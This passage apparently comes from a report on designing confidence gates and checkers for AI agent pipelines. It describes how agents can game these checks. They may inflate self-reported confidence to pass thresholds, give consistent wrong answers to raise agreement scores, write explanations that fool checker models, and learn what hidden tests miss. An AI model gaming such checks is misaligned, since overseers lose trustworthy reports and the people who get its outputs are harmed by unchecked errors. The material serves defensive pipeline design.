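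A random threshold gives the agent less to learn. Suppose the operator draws a new threshold between 0.70 and 0.90 for each output, and the agent knows the range but not the draw. A higher report now raises its chance of passing gradually, so no single number earns the whole bonus. For the agent in the earlier example, with B = 1 and w = 25, the results are:

| Gate and agent | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are right | Largest exaggeration |
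|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.80, honest | 20% | 90% | None |
| Fixed at 0.80, inflating | 40% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Random, honest | 20% | 89% | None |
| Random, inflating | 29% | 85% | 0.10 |

Randomizing the gate does almost no harm if the agent is honest, and it halves the largest exaggeration if the agent isn't. However, the operator must explain why one output passed with a reported confidence of 0.78 when another failed with 0.85, which would be awkward in a benefits office.

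Random thresholds can also make a raised gate less harsh on honest agents, because the chance of approval then rises gradually with reported confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a gradual rule can sort inflating agents as well as a raised gate does, if it is steep enough. In their example, a fixed gate at 0.70 can be replaced by a rule under which the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at a report of 0.55 to certainty at 0.70. An honest agent that reports 0.60 would always fail the fixed gate, but it passes the gradual rule a third of the time. Making the rule slightly less steep than this does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

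If the bonus is so large that even a gate at 1.00 can't keep weak outputs out, the operator can approve a random fraction of the reports that reach it and send the rest to a reviewer. Suppose agents would exaggerate by up to 0.40, and the operator wants only outputs with at least a 0.80 chance of being right. Approving a random quarter of the reports of 1.00 cuts the expected bonus for reaching the gate to a quarter, which halves the maximum exaggeration to 0.20 and keeps the weaker outputs out. But it also sends three-quarters of the outputs that meet the 0.80 standard to a reviewer. Like the other results for random gates, this assumes an agent that maximises a known reward, so the exact figures shouldn't be expected to hold for a language model.

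### Graded review

An operator can get a similar effect without randomness by varying how closely people review each output. A reviewer might spend ten minutes on an output reported at 0.60, five on one at 0.80 and one on one at 0.95. Raising the reported confidence from 0.79 to 0.80 then shortens the review by a few seconds instead of avoiding it altogether. Because the gain from reporting higher confidence is spread across the scale, an agent has much less reason to aim for a particular number.

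Under graded review, the agent still gains a little from every increase in reported confidence, and with no penalty for overstatement it would report 1.00. Graded review also saves less labour than a gate because someone still checks every output. The final decision is often all or nothing, such as whether to issue a refund. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that if the chance of approval rises linearly across the whole confidence scale, the operator can't separate the outputs worth approving from the rest. Graded review therefore makes most sense where extra checking time reliably catches more mistakes, as it may in code review.

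### Asking before the agent knows the stakes

An agent has no reason to inflate its reported confidence if it doesn't know that acceptance depends on it. The operator can let the agent finish its answer, ask for its confidence in a prompt that doesn't mention a gate, and record the number immediately. Arghal and colleagues provide some support for this, because their model's reports separated right answers from wrong ones better when they asked for confidence plainly than when they asked inside the game. But the model also answered worse inside the game, so an operator shouldn't expect the whole improvement from asking in a separate prompt.

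Hiding the gate from the agent is one of the easiest designs to try. The operator can also reveal the gate afterwards, ask again and measure how much the reported confidence changes. But hiding the gate does not reduce ordinary overconfidence, and the agent may discover it anyway. A coding agent may be able to read the pipeline's code, and a model trained in many such pipelines could learn that a question about confidence usually means there is a gate.

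Registered reports also rely on timing, since the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the result. A pipeline's operator can similarly decide, before the agent starts work, which tasks need review. The food-assistance pipeline does this when it sends every case with changed income to a caseworker. For those tasks, the agent's reported confidence has no effect on whether its answer is accepted, but the operator also makes no use of what the agent knows about its own answer.

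### Scores the agent doesn't state

If the gate uses something other than the agent's stated confidence, the agent can't pass by reporting a higher number. One option is to run the agent several times and measure how often its answers agree. In the trivia tests by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, before any training, agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.59 and 0.35 for stated confidence. The drawback is that every answer requires several runs.

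Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On the trivia questions, a trained probe had an AUROC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 0.02. On the medical and common-sense questions, its AUROC fell to about 0.55 and 0.54, barely better than chance. An operator who validated the probe on one kind of task and used it on another would have a gate that looked objective but sorted outputs almost at random.

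A separate model can also act as the checker. Lovén and colleagues recommend training it only to predict whether the agent will succeed, with no reward for approval. Their proof that this restores honest scores makes the strong assumption that the checker knows as much as the agent about the agent's chances. They also show that calibration is a poor measure of how safe such a checker is. If its typical error falls by half, its Brier loss from that error falls by three-quarters, but the share of bad outputs it lets through falls only by about half.

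All these scores become targets once training rewards an agent for passing the gate. A model can increase agreement by learning to give the same wrong answer every time. It can write explanations that raise the checker's score without improving the work. A pipeline can also cause the problem without further training, by generating several drafts and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. Lovén and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks passing drafts higher when they report more confidence, this selection increases the average squared exaggeration on tasks where an honest report would fail the gate. Replacing self-reported confidence makes gaming harder, but the operator still has to audit the results.

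### Letting the agent decide

The operator could drop the score and let the agent choose whether to act or ask a human, which leaves no score to inflate. *Act or Escalate?* tested this choice with eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included a rule of thumb and its accuracy on similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose to implement it or escalate.

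Each model behaved as if it had its own threshold, which the researchers estimated as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The 38-point gap mentioned earlier was between thresholds of 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. The smaller Qwen3.5 model had a threshold of 56%, and the larger one had a threshold of 81%.

The researchers changed this behaviour by telling the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes escalating the better choice whenever accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

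| Change to the prompt or settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation. It made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly only 48–68% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as escalation. The training had taught it to compare costs, but not to judge its own chance of being right.

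Judging its own accuracy is as hard for a model that decides whether to delegate as for one that reports its confidence. GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the implied figure was up to 38 points too low in some conditions and up to 27 points too high in others. Prompt wording can also affect the decision. In *Nudgeability* (2026), changing a prompt's language from confidence to doubt changed open models' delegation rates by a median of 20.6 percentage points across 18 experiments. Whether a model changed its decision on a question was only weakly related to whether it could answer that question without help.

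None of the models in *Act or Escalate?* gained anything by acting. An agent that did gain could choose to act as easily as it could report 0.95 confidence, so replacing the confidence report with a direct choice to act or escalate doesn't remove the incentive. It also leaves the operator with less to audit, because a yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was.

### Criteria that resist gaming

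Operators may be unable to find a set of checks that no agent can game. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that no such set exists for AI systems that review scientific papers. Other researchers had proposed a moratorium on AI reviews until developers could show that the systems resist gaming. Hullman replies that scientific quality doesn't reduce to a small, stable set of features that a machine can detect, so a reviewer has to rely on proxies, such as whether a result survives changes to the analysis. Authors who want to be published will then put more effort into doing well on the proxies and less into valuable work that the proxies don't measure.

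The argument also applies to gates that count sources, passed checks or agreeing runs. In Hullman's example of robustness, a result that holds in 80% of the alternative analyses someone chose to run isn't necessarily 80% likely to be true, because nobody drew those analyses at random from a well-defined population. Repeated runs of an agent do come from a definite source, the model, but their agreement measures how consistently the model answers, so four matching answers out of five don't mean an 80% chance of being right.

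Many agent outputs eventually turn out right or wrong, which gives gates an advantage over scientific review. A hidden test of whether a program works measures what the operator wants much more closely than any checklist measures scientific quality. Hullman's argument is therefore strongest for outputs that nobody can grade, such as research summaries and strategic advice, and weaker for those with clear outcomes. But even a hidden test covers only some of what a program should do, and an agent trained against it for long enough may learn what it leaves out.

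Hullman separates basic integrity checks, such as looking for invented citations, from attempts to score quality. Hullman asks developers to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect, when it fails and how people will adapt to it, but doesn't conclude that people should abandon automated checks. For a gate that requires three sources, an operator might write that the count is meant to indicate independent support, that it fails when the sources share an origin, and that agents will probably cite whatever is easiest to find. On that description, the operator could justify blocking an output with fewer than three sources, but not accepting one only because it has three.
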